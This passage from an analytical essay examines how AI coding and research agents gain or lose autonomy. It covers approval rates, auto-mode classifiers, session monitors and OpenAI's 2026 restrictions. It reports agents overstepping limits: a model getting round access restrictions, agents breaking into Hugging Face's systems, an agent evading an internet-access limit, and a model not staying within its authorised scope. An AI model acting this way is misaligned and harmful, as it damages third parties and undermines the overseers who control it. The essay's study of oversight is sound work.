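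*SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real coding sessions, partly conflicts with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the *SWE-chat* data, Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts, once it had finished its turn, so counting interruptions misses most cases of user dissatisfaction. The two samples may contain different kinds of users, so neither result disproves the other.

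### What people catch when they approve each action

Human approval protects against mistakes only if the person reads what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the individual actions Claude Code asks about. They reject 39% of its plans, so they disagree when a request seems worth reading.

To test how well human approval catches dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

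About 83% of the dangerous commands got through at the beginning, and about 95% by the end. The increase looks like automation complacency, but the high starting rate matters more, because a company that relied on this kind of approval would have had little protection at any time.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their approval to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

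These figures come from the developer, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful. The comparison also leaves out the harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

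When approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the company's policy suggests, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out. The paper notes that the value of approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals, and testing reviewers with planted errors that cannot take effect. By the same reasoning, some new users in the Claude Code study who approved each action by hand probably gave Claude nearly as much freedom as experienced users who approved everything in advance.

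Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It supports the decision with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

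Unlike most evidence about autonomy, this comparison includes actual failures, but it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

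Auto mode includes a simple form of demotion. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, without waiting for harm to occur. However, manual approval did much worse than the automatic check in Anthropic's own study. A user who has seen few requests that day may be more alert than the average tester, but returning to manual approval may not make the agent safer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

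The case for auto mode is that an automatic check works better than a distracted person. That can justify removing a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that Claude has become reliable enough for the tasks it now does alone. The default also applies to every project, whether careful or careless.

### AI-led research inside laboratories

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models produced the figure by judging how much of the work Claude directed.

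Those ratings could be too generous. But if the raters had often mistaken ordinary assistance for leadership, the February figure would probably not have been so low. Much of the increase is therefore likely to be real, provided that the company did not change the raters or their instructions.

The figure does not show how often the work failed. Claude might lead more of the work because it has become more reliable, because researchers have handed over the easiest projects, or because competition has made them less patient. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to publish failure rates for similar projects led by Claude and by people. Without those rates, the figure is good evidence that autonomy has grown quickly, but it does not show whether the growth was justified.

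OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliability. It reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI published this figure with its claim to have built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

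The figure covers only successful tasks. If 60% of all such tasks had succeeded, fewer than 30% of them would have succeeded without help. The figure also counts every intervention the same way, whether a person corrected a serious mistake, supplied a missing fact or asked for something new. An AI classifier made the judgements, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones people find hardest to check. The absence of an intervention also does not prove that nothing went wrong, since Rahman and colleagues' data include runs that were successful but harmful.

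Even so, autonomy roughly follows reliability, as it should. Agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, and they apparently got it. Very little of what they produced was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. This fits the evidence that agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research.

Supervision per agent is probably shrinking, though. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Even if researchers had only watched their agents, they could have spent about two and a half hours on each agent-day. Interventions could become rarer because agents need less help or because nobody has time to notice that they need it, and the published figures would look the same in either case.

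### Demotions in 2026

If autonomy follows reliability, agents should lose autonomy when they fail. OpenAI restricted its own models several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how this works in practice.

| What OpenAI restricted | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Incidents during limited use |
| Training of its latest models, from July | An attack by its agents on another company |
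| Research use of GPT-6 Astra, in August | Preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber capability |
| Training and tool use of its most capable models, in September | An incident during a training run |
| The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |

The first case is the most complete, because OpenAI has described both the withdrawal and the return. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on hard problems for very long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes got round restrictions on its access, where earlier models would have stopped. The company's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. Each action could look acceptable by itself even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

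OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

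This is a fairly good example of demotion and promotion. The model lost its freedom because of what it did, and regained some after a test of relevant behaviour. But the test used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it protects better against repeats of the old failures than against new ones. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model's return, but did not say how much the model had done in that time. The evidence also concerns the model together with its monitor, so it would not justify letting the model work without one.

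The July pause followed a more serious failure. Agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to the company's incident report. OpenAI then shut down the service on which it trained models, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI did reduce autonomy after the failure, but about a week later and after Hugging Face had noticed the attack.

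In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible capabilities, not because it had failed at its work. That can be sensible, since a rare failure does more damage if the model is more dangerous. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. Restricting one model had moved much of the work to others, so a company that demotes an agent also needs to check whatever takes over from it.

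The September pause was wider. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got round a limit on its internet access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts describe the pause as a reaction to incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself will judge when that condition is met.

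GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a planned test changing a release decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. However, OpenAI was withholding new autonomy, which is easier than withdrawing autonomy that customers already depend on.

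OpenAI has since made such checks more regular through the safety reviews it described in November. These reviews should lead it to base some decisions on planned tests rather than incidents, although the first case shows that a test can miss a failure that appears within weeks of real use.

These cases support the claim that a developer will withdraw freedom after a conspicuous failure more strongly than the claim that autonomy falls whenever failures rise. Three of the five restrictions followed incidents, and none followed a measured increase in ordinary mistakes. We also know only about the restrictions that became public, and outsiders would probably never hear of a failure that a company noticed but did not act on.

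### The missing experiment

None of these studies uses the same tasks and outside scoring to compare agents whose autonomy depends on their record with agents whose autonomy is fixed. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether graduated autonomy is better than choosing a sensible level and keeping it.

Of these, *Hedwig* (2026) comes closest. It describes a coding agent that relaxes some of its checks when a user approves most of its proposals. The researchers simulated a cautious user, who refused every change to interfaces, data models and configuration, and a permissive one, who approved 95% of proposals. With the permissive user, the agent learned to do low-risk work without first getting its plan approved, though security-sensitive files still triggered a check. The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code given fixed written instructions to ask or to proceed.

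This study does compare adaptive autonomy with fixed autonomy, but its users were simulated and it covered only 11 operations. It measured whether the agent asked for approval when the user would have wanted it to, not whether the resulting code was more reliable. The agent also treats approval as a sign of trust. Real Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, more than the simulated permissive user did, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones. An agent that is given more autonomy when users approve its requests could therefore gain it because they are inattentive, much as falling correction rates can mislead a promotion rule.

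A better experiment would give the same tasks to four groups of agents. The first group would always need approval, and the second would always work without it. In the third, each agent would gain or lose autonomy according to its record. Each agent in the fourth would be paired with one in the third and given the same level of autonomy at the same times, regardless of its own record, to control for the effect of the changes themselves.

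The paired group matters because the graduated agents might do well only because people supervised them closely at the start, when everyone was still learning. If the graduated agents made fewer harmful mistakes than their partners, the advantage would have to come from matching freedom to each agent's record. If both groups did equally well, the company could use a fixed timetable and skip measuring each agent's record.

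Scorers who did not know which group an agent belonged to would count the harmful mistakes that reached real use, the work completed and the hours people spent on supervision. They could not leave all of this to AI, because in Rahman and colleagues' tests the strongest of six AI judges correctly identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

The experiment would need to be large. If harmful mistakes occurred in 4% of tasks under one arrangement and 2% under another, each group would need about 1,140 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, each group would need about 11,700. Samples of these sizes are feasible for short coding tasks. For research projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues, at $3,000 each, even 1,140 tasks would cost about $3.4 million per group.

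Testing demotion would require making some agents less reliable on purpose. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could give these agents a modification with a known fault and count the harmful mistakes they made before their autonomy level fell. If the fault raised an agent's error rate from 2% to 12%, and the system checked its record every 50 outputs, the agent would produce about six bad outputs before the first check. For a self-modifying agent, this count may be more useful than the average success rate, because it measures how much damage a bad change can do before anyone responds.

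A company that already promotes agents could run a smaller version at little extra cost. When 200 skills qualify for more freedom, it could promote 100 at random and keep the others under supervision for another month. Outside scorers would then take a sample from each group and examine both the agents' uncorrected output and what reached users. They could see whether the skills were reliable enough without approval, and how many mistakes approval had been stopping.
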